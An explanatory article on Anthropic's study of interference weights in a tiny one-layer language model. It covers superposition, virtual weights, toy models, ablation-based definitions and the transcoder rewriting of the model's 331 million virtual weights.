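# Interference weights in a tiny language model: how Anthropic identified and measured them

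## What interference weights are and why they obstruct reading a network

An interference weight is a connection between two understandable parts of a neural network that does not improve the network's behaviour and may make it worse. Such weights arise when a network has to route many connections through a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart. They are a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs, because they can be as large as the useful connections.

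On 21 August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of these weights in a language model small enough to examine connection by connection. They found that helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it matters. Most of the connections can be removed with almost no effect on the output, and nearly all of those with the most effect are helpful. However, the helpful connections that remain still outnumber the original model's parameters, and are far too many for a person to read.

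### How a one-layer transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that software splits the text into beforehand. Anthropic's small model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, but it has one layer, while large models have dozens.

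The model first looks up each token's embedding, which here is a vector of 256 numbers. It then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, which holds one 256-dimensional vector at each token position. Every later part of the model reads from the residual stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

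The attention layer moves information between positions. In this model it has four heads working in parallel. At each position, a head divides its attention among that position and all the earlier ones, in shares that add up to one. It reads from the residual stream at each of these positions and adds the weighted mixture to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the activations of 1,024 neurons, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), multiplies by a second matrix to return to 256 dimensions, and adds the result to the stream.

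Last comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into 4,096 scores called logits, one for each candidate token. The softmax makes these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices to lower the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. The loss is ln 4096, or about 8.32 nats per token, when the model guesses uniformly among 4,096 tokens, and about 0.69 when it gives the right token a probability of one half. A rise of 0.01 nats means the right token has typically lost about 1% of its probability.

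Since every part only adds to the stream, the logits are a sum over paths. One path runs straight from the current position's embeddings to the unembedding, another goes through attention, and a third goes through the MLP. Turner and colleagues use the example of ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter whose name occurs in the training text in capitalised titles of academic papers. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", yet none of the three paths gives "E" its highest score. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths score it fairly high.

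The stray scores are puzzling because ACETYLCHOLINATION is not a technical term and a lower-case "ely" makes little sense in a word that is otherwise in capitals. They may reflect something the model learned from other contexts, or they may be noise that affected its predictions too little for training to remove. The way networks store information makes such noise likely.

### Features, neurons and superposition

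Many neurons seem hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious units for describing a network. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many researchers prefer to work with features. These are recognisable properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as directions in its activation space. A feature's direction need not line up with any single neuron.

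The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Because the directions overlap, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data and found that it depends on sparsity. If each feature is absent from most inputs, two overlapping features seldom occur together, so interference does little harm. When features are active most of the time, the network stores only as many as it has dimensions.

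A small case shows where the unwanted connections come from. Suppose a network has to carry three features through two dimensions and then recover them. If the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0),\qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

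Let $W$ be the matrix with these three vectors as columns. Multiplying the feature values by $W$ squeezes them into two numbers, and multiplying by the transpose $W^T$ reads them out again. The two steps together amount to a single matrix that connects features to features:

$$W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The intended matrix passes each feature through unchanged, so it has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The six entries of −0.5 connect unrelated features. No choice of directions would produce the intended matrix, because a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two and the 3×3 identity matrix has rank three.

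The harm the six entries do depends on the input. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readout is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero, so the answer is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the readout is (0.5, 0.5, −1), and both come back at half strength. If features are rarely active together in the training data, this error adds little to the average loss, so training does little to remove it.

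Researchers now dispute whether superposition explains how neurons behave in large networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, and the neurons would then look polysemantic even without superposition. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. In his view, architectural problems and weak tools made the neurons of early image models look like arbitrary mixtures. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons they studied in a current language model have either one function or one that far outweighs the others. At Anthropic, Shone and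 Dunlap (2026) estimate in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

### From crowded features to crowded weights

Interference weights belong to the connections between units, not to the neurons those disputes concern. The 2021 framework paper showed how to write these connections down. Because the residual stream only adds together what is written to it, researchers can multiply the matrix one part of the model uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later part uses to read from it. The product gives the direct effect of every unit in the first part on every unit in the second. Elhage and colleagues called the entries of such products virtual weights. The model's files store only the original matrices, so virtual weights have to be calculated from them.

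On the direct path of Anthropic's small model, the two matrices are the embedding and the unembedding. The token "IN" has a vector of 256 numbers in the embedding, the candidate next token "E" has one in the unembedding, and their dot product is the virtual weight from "IN" to "E". There are 4,096 × 4,096 virtual weights, about 16.8 million, but the two matrices hold only about 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each weight independently. Raising the weight from "IN" to "E" requires changing the vector for "IN" or the vector for "E", and either change also shifts thousands of other weights.

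In larger models, more neurons have to share each dimension of the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So halfway up a 50-layer transformer, by the framework paper's calculation, the layers below contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and these neurons have to pass information through it to as many neurons above.

Chris Olah of Anthropic called this crowding among connections weight superposition, in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Olah imagines a larger network in which every feature has a dimension to itself, and in which "ideal weights" $W^*$ link the features of one layer, X, to those of the next, Y. In the real, smaller network, feature $i$ of layer X has some direction $U^X_i$ and feature $j$ of layer Y some direction $U^Y_j$. The ideal weight between them then spreads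 out into a whole matrix, the outer product of the two directions, and the real weight matrix is roughly the sum of all of these:

$$W \simeq \sum_{i,j} W^*_{i,j}\; U^X_i \otimes U^Y_j$$

The overlap between two ideal weights is the overlap between their sources multiplied by the overlap between their targets. Suppose the features of both layers form the triangle above, and the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to its counterpart and 0 otherwise. The connection from feature 1 to its counterpart then receives 1 from its own ideal weight and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 from each of the other two nonzero ideal weights, for a total of 1.5. The connection from feature 1 to the counterpart of feature 2 should be 0, but it receives −0.5, −0.5 and 0.25, for a total of −0.75.

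So overlap can strengthen necessary connections as well as create unnecessary ones. Olah calls this strengthening "constructive interference" and contrasts it with the superposition of features, where overlap always seems to do harm.

He has since come to doubt that ideal weights simply add up. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two features that share one dimension but point in opposite directions, where the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, although adding the two ideal weights would give 4. They suspect that the shared weight is sometimes closer to the largest ideal weight than to the sum. This would change the arithmetic in the triangle example, but there would still be more features than dimensions.

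Some of a trained model's virtual weights are useful, and others are by-products of crowding. Turner and colleagues define an interference weight as a linear connection between interpretable components, running through the residual stream, that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Other definitions exist and cover different things. Their clearest example is the direct weight from the same token, "IN", to "utions". It is the largest of all the direct weights from "IN" to possible next tokens, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction on that text, it makes the prediction worse. If training could have set the virtual weights directly, there would have been no reason to make this one large. As far as the three researchers know, nobody had previously demonstrated such a weight in a trained transformer by its effect on the training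 loss.

The "utions" weight connects two tokens, with no neuron or learned feature in between. Turner and colleagues hope this will make the example convincing to people who disagree about the right units for the rest of a network, which seems fair. If Cammarata is right about neurons, there may be less interference among the MLP's connections than Anthropic's researchers have assumed, but 4,096 tokens still have to share 256 dimensions.

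### Describing the whole network or one prompt at a time

A weight that seldom changes an answer would matter little to someone who only wants to use the model, but it matters to someone who wants to understand how the model works. The most ambitious goal of mechanistic interpretability is a global description, which explains the network's computation for every input, much as source code describes what a program does with any data. Weights are the natural basis for such a description because they stay the same across inputs, while activations change. With a correct global description, a researcher could learn what can activate a given feature without first finding a text that activates it.

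Interference weights make a network hard to read because two features that never occur together in real text can still have a large virtual weight between them, which looks like part of a mechanism. A list of the strongest inputs to a feature therefore mixes real connections with accidental ones. Discarding the small weights doesn't fix this, because the two kinds of connection can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues recall seeing this overlap in an earlier one-layer model, in a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text).

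In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that avoids this obstacle. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), describes a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. The transcoder is a wide layer of features that learns to approximate what the MLPs compute and is easier to interpret. The method then draws an attribution graph for one prompt at a time, tracing the steps from the prompt to the model's output through the features active on that prompt. If two features are never active together, even a large weight between them cannot appear in any such graph. Olah and colleagues wrote a few months later that avoiding interference weights was the "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs.

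The method gives up generality, because an attribution graph explains the model's response to only one prompt. Even many graphs cannot rule out a mechanism that none of the chosen prompts triggered. To describe the model globally, researchers would have to separate the real weights from the accidental ones, and Olah and colleagues think that this "may be the fundamental bottleneck". They also warn against treating the accidental weights as imaginary, because the network does compute with them. One hypothesis is that these weights are a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to provoke a mistake.

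According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted much of its effort over the past year from the long-term project of fully decomposing networks to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The study of interference weights appeared during that year, but it addresses a question from the older project.

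## Choosing a definition and testing it where the true circuit is known

Researchers need a way to identify interference weights before they can remove them. In their 2025 note on toy models, Olah and colleagues give two definitions of an interference weight, and a weight can meet one but not the other.

### Ideal weights or effect on the loss

One definition compares the matrix of virtual weights, $U$, with the ideal weights $W^*$ from Olah's 2023 note. Interference is the difference between them:

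$$U = W^* + \text{interference}$$

The other definition depends only on what the weight does. A researcher ablates one virtual weight, which means setting it to zero and leaving everything else alone, and measures how the average loss changes:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U)$$

A weight counts as real if the loss rises, because the network was using it, and as interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

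The two definitions give different results in the triangle example. When the features of both layers form triangles, the connection from feature 1 to its counterpart has a virtual weight of 1.5, while the ideal weight is 1. Compared with the ideal, 0.5 of this weight is interference. When feature 1 is active alone with value 1, the readout is 1.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25. Ablating the weight reduces the readout to 0 and raises the squared error to 1, so by the loss definition the entire weight is real.

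Turner and colleagues use the loss definition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They classify each weight the model has instead of looking for a hidden set of "real" weights behind them. There is a strong practical reason to do this, because nobody knows the ideal weights of a trained language model. To estimate them, researchers would have to make every connection a free parameter and train the enlarged network. Olah and colleagues expect most interference to disappear under such training, but they list several ways the results could be misleading. Features are seldom perfectly clean, so the loss may slightly favour some interference weights. Training several of the enlarged matrices at once could change the features themselves. The enlarged network might also learn connections that had no counterpart in the original network.

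Another way to find the ideal weights might be compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few mixtures of them. But these methods only work if the ideal weights simply add up, which Olah and colleagues doubt.

Ablation needs only the trained model and some text, but it cannot show how far crowding has distorted a useful weight, or which connections the network would have had with more room. If crowding has reduced a useful weight to zero, ablating that weight changes nothing, so the method cannot detect the loss.

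Which weights count as interference also depends on the text used to measure the loss. A weight between two features that never occur together in that text has no effect on the loss, so it counts as interference even if an unusual input could activate both. Such a weight could still matter to an attacker, since interference may be linked to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models the amount of superposition affects how well a network withstands altered inputs, and that training for robustness affects superposition.

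### The pattern that prompted the idea

Anthropic's researchers began to suspect interference weights while studying an earlier one-layer language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of that model's 512 MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a wide layer that learns to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of active features. The version they studied most closely had 4,096 features. For each feature, they calculated the virtual weight to every possible next token. They called these weights logit weights and plotted them as a histogram.

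The histogram of token weights for a feature that responds to Hebrew text has two humps. A small one far to the right contains Hebrew characters and the byte fragments that make them up, which the feature should promote. Nearly all the other tokens are in a large hump around zero. They have nothing to do with Hebrew, yet their weights spread to both sides of zero.

For the base64 feature, the humps overlap, partly because some genuine base64 weights are modest, as Bricken and colleagues expected. For example, the token "fr" occurs in base64 strings but is also an abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to raise the token's score only a little. These modest weights are as large as some of those in the main hump, which the researchers thought was mostly interference.

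As a check, they trained a second transformer on the same data with the same settings but a different random seed, which changes the starting values of the weights. They matched features across the two models by how similar their activations were. Both models had a feature for Arabic script. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23. On a scatter plot of the logit weights, with one model on each axis, the Arabic tokens cluster at the top right, where both weights are high, and the other tokens form a nearly round cloud in the middle.

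The most extreme case was a pair of features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One in citations, and predict the full stop that comes next. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a high weight in both models. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's effect on other tokens may hardly matter if the rest of the network already makes those tokens implausible.

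The researchers supported this with another comparison, multiplying each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next. By this measure, features that fired together in the two models also tended to help predict the same tokens. The weights that affected predictions on real text were similar in the two models, while many of the others differed, as one would expect if the others were by-products of crowding. But the researchers could not confirm this, because nobody knew what the language model's weights were supposed to be.

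### Reproducing the pattern with a known circuit

Olah and colleagues turned to toy models because there the right answer is known. They started with the one that Elhage and colleagues had used to demonstrate superposition:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

This extends the triangle example from three features to a list of features $x$ and adds a learned offset $b$. The 2022 paper used it to study how features arrange themselves. Olah and colleagues treat it as a very simple circuit that should connect each feature only to itself, so the ideal weights form the identity matrix.

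Their version has 100 features and 20 dimensions. Each feature is active in 2% of inputs, and any two are active together in about one input in 2,500. All 10,000 virtual weights come from the 2,000 numbers in $W$, and only the 100 weights on the diagonal should exist.

The histogram of the trained model's weights, pooled across all features, looks much like the histogram for the single Hebrew feature. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy with a different seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between them. The language model showed the same pattern, but in the toy model the cause is certain. Turner and colleagues also report that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit the toy model was trained to implement, which supports the loss definition.

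Olah and colleagues stopped training early because this gave a better match to the language model. With more training, the real weights in the two copies agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. In a related model trained to convergence, where features were active 25% of the time, the features formed pentagons. Any two directions in a pentagon are 72 or 144 degrees apart, so if they all have length 1, every interference weight within the pentagon is about 0.31 or −0.81. Interference weights can therefore be orderly, and a regular pattern in the weights doesn't show that they do anything useful.

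Another variant had two sets of 100 features, and each input contained two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. These large negative weights cause no errors, because the ReLU removes the negative readings they produce.

### A harder circuit, where size is no guide

The identity circuit is too easy in one respect. Its real weights stand apart from the rest, so a researcher could simply discard the small ones. To reproduce the overlap in the base64 feature, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a more complicated circuit:

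$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ each have 128 features, and $v$ is −0.1 for every output. The matrix $A$ is divided into eight blocks of 16 features, with no connections between blocks. Within a block each possible connection exists with probability 0.1 and has a random strength between 0 and 1. About 205 of the 16,384 possible connections therefore exist. The network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions, with one matrix leading in and another leading out:

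$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b)$$

When each input feature is active 30% of the time, the trained network's real and interference weights overlap in size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this model that no size cut-off can separate the two.

Olah and colleagues had to search for this example because they wanted real and interference weights to overlap, and two seeds to give solutions that were neither the same nor starkly different. They achieved both only in networks they had not trained to convergence. Because they picked the settings to resemble the language model, the resemblance shows that crowding can produce such a pattern, but it is weaker evidence that crowding did so in the 2023 model. They have low confidence in all the note's claims.

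Independent work by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) in *Matryoshka attribution* supports the result. They rebuilt the harder model at Stanford from the written description and got the same behaviour consistently once they froze $W_{\text{down}}$, leaving only $W_{\text{up}}$ and the bias to be trained. This meant training couldn't change which input features overlap, so their version probably has more interference forced on it than the original did.

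### Cheaper scores than ablation

Ablating 16,384 weights one at a time is easy. But ten million features, fewer than Anthropic's largest transcoders have, could have as many as $10^{14}$ connections between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four scores that are much cheaper to calculate. For a weight $U_{ij}$ from input feature $x_j$ to output feature $\hat y_i$, Arora and colleagues write them as follows, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

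| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | $U_{ij}$ | A large weight |
| Expected attribution | $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i>0)\,x_j]\;U_{ij}$ | A large weight whose source is often active when its target is |
| Target-weighted attribution | $\dfrac{\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i\,x_j]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]}\;U_{ij}$ | The same, with more credit when the target is strongly active |
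| Frequency | $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}(x_j>0)\,\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i>0)]$ | Source and target often active together, whatever the weight |

The researchers counted a weight as real if ablating it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then checked how well each score identified the real weights. The usual measures are precision, the share of selected weights that are real, and recall, the share of real weights selected.

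Recall is a poor measure here because it treats every real weight as equally important. Suppose a network has 100 real weights, and ten of them provide 90% of the total benefit. If a score selects only those ten, its recall is 10%. Olah and colleagues replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of the $\Delta L$ values of the selected weights, which in this example would be 90% of the possible total. They found the results on this measure "much more promising".

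Loss gain still measures each weight alone, and Arora and colleagues object that weights can interact. Suppose two features always fire together, and one raises a token's logit by 1 while the other lowers it by 1. If the logit is already at its best value, ablating either weight alone increases the loss, so both look useful. Yet ablating both would leave the loss unchanged. Arora and colleagues therefore kept only the highest-scoring weights, set all the others to zero together, and measured the loss of the resulting model.

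They also tried learning the scores with their own method, Matryoshka attribution, which gives every weight an adjustable score. At each training step it chooses at random how many weights to keep, favours those with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss. This method and an existing one based on gradients did far better than the four scores that are quick to compute, even on the tests from the 2025 note. The best version also ranked the interference weights by how harmful they were, and removing the most harmful ones left a network with a lower loss than the complete one.

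The toy result is encouraging because it shows that, with a good enough ranking, researchers can remove harmful weights together and improve the network. However, the learned method has to store a score for every virtual weight, which the easily computed scores were meant to avoid. A one-layer language model is small enough for researchers to write out all its virtual weights, but ablating each one over enough text already takes a lot of computation.

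## Training the one-layer model and writing out its virtual weights

The model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has about 2.9 million parameters. The researchers kept it this small because their most accurate measurements take too much computation to run on large models. They also left out standard components that would make a connection's strength vary from one text to the next. This let them rewrite the trained model as 331 million virtual weights plus a correction term, with exactly the same output.

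### Design and training

The embedding and unembedding together hold about 2.1 million of the parameters, the MLP about 520,000 and the four attention heads about 260,000. Each head has 64 dimensions.

The model has only one layer, so its MLP's output doesn't feed into another MLP, and no attention head's output feeds into another head. Connections can run from a token or a position to an MLP feature or a logit, or from a feature to a logit. The only other connections determine how the heads divide their attention. Each token and logit corresponds to an entry in the vocabulary, so its meaning is already clear, and only the MLP requires a search for interpretable units.

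Most language models apply layer normalisation each time a layer reads from the residual stream. This operation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, and then applies a learned scaling and offset. Elhage and colleagues showed in their 2021 framework that researchers can absorb everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a token's effect on a feature would vary between sentences. Anthropic's small model has no normalisation, so each path is a fixed product of matrices. It also has no biases, the constants that a layer adds to its result. Their absence matters less, because a bias is equivalent to a weight from an extra input that always equals one.

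The model marks each token's position by adding a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to its embedding. Unlike the popular rotary method, this puts position information in the residual stream, so the researchers can give every position its own virtual weights, as they do for tokens.

They used the first 4,096 tokens from the tokenizer of Pleias-1.2B, a publicly released language model, as the vocabulary. A small vocabulary keeps the rewritten model manageable. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, which gave a single attention head about 2.5 billion token-to-logit weights.

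Turner and colleagues trained the model on documents labelled as English or code from Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection. They used 95,464 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 98 million tokens, and trained on each sequence once. The training loss fell from 8.93 to 3.33 nats. The loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats, which means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 3.4%, compared with 0.02% for a uniform guess.

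The training loss was still falling when the run ended. A longer run might have changed the balance between useful and interfering weights, because interference in Olah's toy models became more orderly as training continued.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

The researchers expected the MLP's 1,024 neurons to be polysemantic, so they trained a transcoder to stand in for them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed this method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to describe connections that hold for every input. Suppose a feature before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, and an experiment on one text shows that it activates a second feature after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the second feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

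A transcoder avoids this problem because it replaces the whole MLP. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The direct weight from a token to a feature is the dot product of the token's embedding and the feature's encoder vector, so it is the same in every text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the tokens with the largest weights included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could infer from the weights alone that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

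If $x$ is the residual stream after attention, the transcoder computes its features $f$ and its prediction $\hat y$ of the MLP's output as follows:

$$f = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Anthropic's version has 4,096 features, four for each neuron in the MLP. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise sets it to zero:

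$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike an ordinary ReLU, a JumpReLU can remove false readings without weakening true ones. Suppose $z$ is 2 when a feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU outputs the false 0.3 unchanged. Subtracting 0.5 first would remove it, but would also reduce the true reading to 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the true reading at 2 and sets the false one to 0.

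The threshold $\theta$ is hard to train because a tiny change in it almost never changes the output for any one input, so the usual gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that the average loss over many inputs does change, because a few inputs are close enough to the threshold to cross it. They estimate the gradient from the inputs that fall within a small window around $\theta$. The width of this window is called the bandwidth. Turner and colleagues set the bandwidth to 2 and started the thresholds at 0.1, as in Anthropic's recipe for sparse autoencoders, which Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give in *Circuits Updates*.

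Training minimises the transcoder's error plus a penalty on active features, where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector. Without this factor, training could halve the penalty without changing the output, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. The researchers raised $\lambda$ steadily from 0 to 2.0 over the run, which covered about 1.6 billion activation vectors.

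This penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it pushes the transcoder to underestimate how strongly features activate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by penalising only the number of active features, and Conerly and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for large activations.

No transcoder reproduces an MLP perfectly. At each token, Turner and colleagues calculate their transcoder's error, $e = \text{MLP}(x) - \hat y$, multiply it by the unembedding and add the result to the logits. This correction makes the rewritten model's output match the original's. They leave it out of all their scores because no virtual weight accounts for it.

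### The six families of weights

At each position $q$, the rewritten model takes a list $t_q$ of 5,120 numbers, with one entry for each of the 4,096 tokens and one for each of the 1,024 positions. Two entries are 1, marking the current token and its position, and the rest are 0. The matrix $W_{EP}$, which puts the token embeddings and the position vectors side by side, turns $t_q$ into the starting value of the residual stream.

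Attention mixes these lists. If head $h$ at position $q$ gives position $k$ a share $A^{(h)}_{qk}$ of its attention, the "moved" token list is

$$m^{(h)}_q = \sum_{k \le q} A^{(h)}_{qk}\,t_k$$

In the text "the cat the", a head at the third token might give shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three positions. The moved list then has 0.7 for "the", which occurs twice (0.5 + 0.2), and 0.3 for "cat". It also has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the entries for the three positions. Given the shares, the head's effect on any logit is a weighted sum of fixed weights.

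The logits $z_q$ and features $f_q$ are then

$$f_q = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta\Big(W_{TF}\,t_q + \sum_h W^{(h)}_{TOF}\,m^{(h)}_q + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$z_q = W_{TL}\,t_q + \sum_h W^{(h)}_{TOL}\,m^{(h)}_q + W_{FL}\,f_q + W_U\,(b_{\text{dec}} + e_q)$$

These equations contain five families of virtual weights, and the QK family produces the attention shares. QK stands for query and key, the two vectors a head compares to set how much it attends to a position. OV stands for output and value, the matrices that determine what the head reads from that position and what it writes.

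| Family | Matrix product | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | $W_U W_{EP}$ | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Tokens→Features | $W_{\text{enc}} W_{EP}$ | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features→Logits | $W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | $W_U W^{(h)}_{OV} W_{EP}$ | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | $W_{\text{enc}} W^{(h)}_{OV} W_{EP}$ | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
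| QK | $W_{EP}^T W^{(h)}_{QK} W_{EP}$ | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
| Total | | | 331,350,016 |

In the family names, "Tokens" includes positions. Each attention score is the sum of four QK weights, because the current token and its position each have a weight to the other token and to that token's position. A softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention. About 2.1 million of the QK weights connect a position to a later one, and these have no effect because a head in this kind of model never attends to later text.

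The model's heads have the same limits when it is written out as virtual weights. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep". If it raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This is because the attention share depends only on the first two words of the phrase, while the effect on the logits depends only on "keep" and the word to be predicted. The model would therefore still make some such mistakes even if training could set every virtual weight freely.

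### Why training cannot set the weights one by one

The 331 million virtual weights are computed from about 4.5 million learned numbers, or one for every 74 weights. This count includes the transcoder's encoder and decoder but not the MLP they replace.

The simplest case is the direct path from tokens to logits, where, leaving positions aside, 16.8 million weights come from about 2.1 million numbers. Even the smaller figure overstates the freedom that training has. Multiplying the embedding $W_E$ by an invertible 256 × 256 matrix and the unembedding $W_U$ by its inverse leaves their product unchanged, so the number of independent choices is

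$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 256 - 256^2 = 2{,}031{,}616$$

This is about one choice for every eight weights. The product passes through 256 dimensions, so its rank is at most 256. If training has set all the weights from 256 tokens whose embeddings are linearly independent, the list of weights from each of the other 3,840 tokens must be a weighted sum of those 256 tokens' lists.

According to Elhage and colleagues, the optimal behavior for a model with only this path is to store an approximate table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. In a larger model, the path supplies whatever the other paths miss, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". There is no reason to expect such a table to have a rank as low as 256, so the model can only approximate it, and some of the errors will be large weights between unrelated tokens.

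The heads are even more constrained because each works in only 64 dimensions. Each of a head's virtual weight matrices has more than 20 million entries but a rank of at most 64. The position vectors are not learned, so training can change the weight from a position to a logit only by changing that logit's unembedding vector, which every other path to the logit also uses.

The limit on rank is also why the researchers need the rewritten model to ablate a single weight. Setting one entry of $W_U W_E$ to zero adds a matrix of rank one, which can raise the rank to 257, so changing the original parameters generally can't remove one virtual weight without changing others.

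### Where the rewritten model could mislead

An exact rewriting can still use units that combine unrelated meanings. Turner and colleagues report that several of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and they think the four heads probably are too. A weight into a feature with two unrelated meanings could improve predictions related to one meaning and worsen those related to the other, and any average over the text would combine the two effects.

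The transcoder may also compute its output differently from the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* warns of this in its own transcoders, which had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% on an 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the one-layer model, the correction term guarantees the right output only while all the weights are in place. When the researchers remove some weights, the transcoder determines how the features change, and the original MLP might have responded differently.

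Recent evidence makes this concern more serious. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders for larger models. Only the features that closely matched a single neuron, in both what they read and what they wrote, corresponded reliably to something in the MLP. The others varied more between training runs and poorly matched how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. In one comparison, about 9,800 of roughly 32,000 features reappeared after retraining with a different seed, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron.

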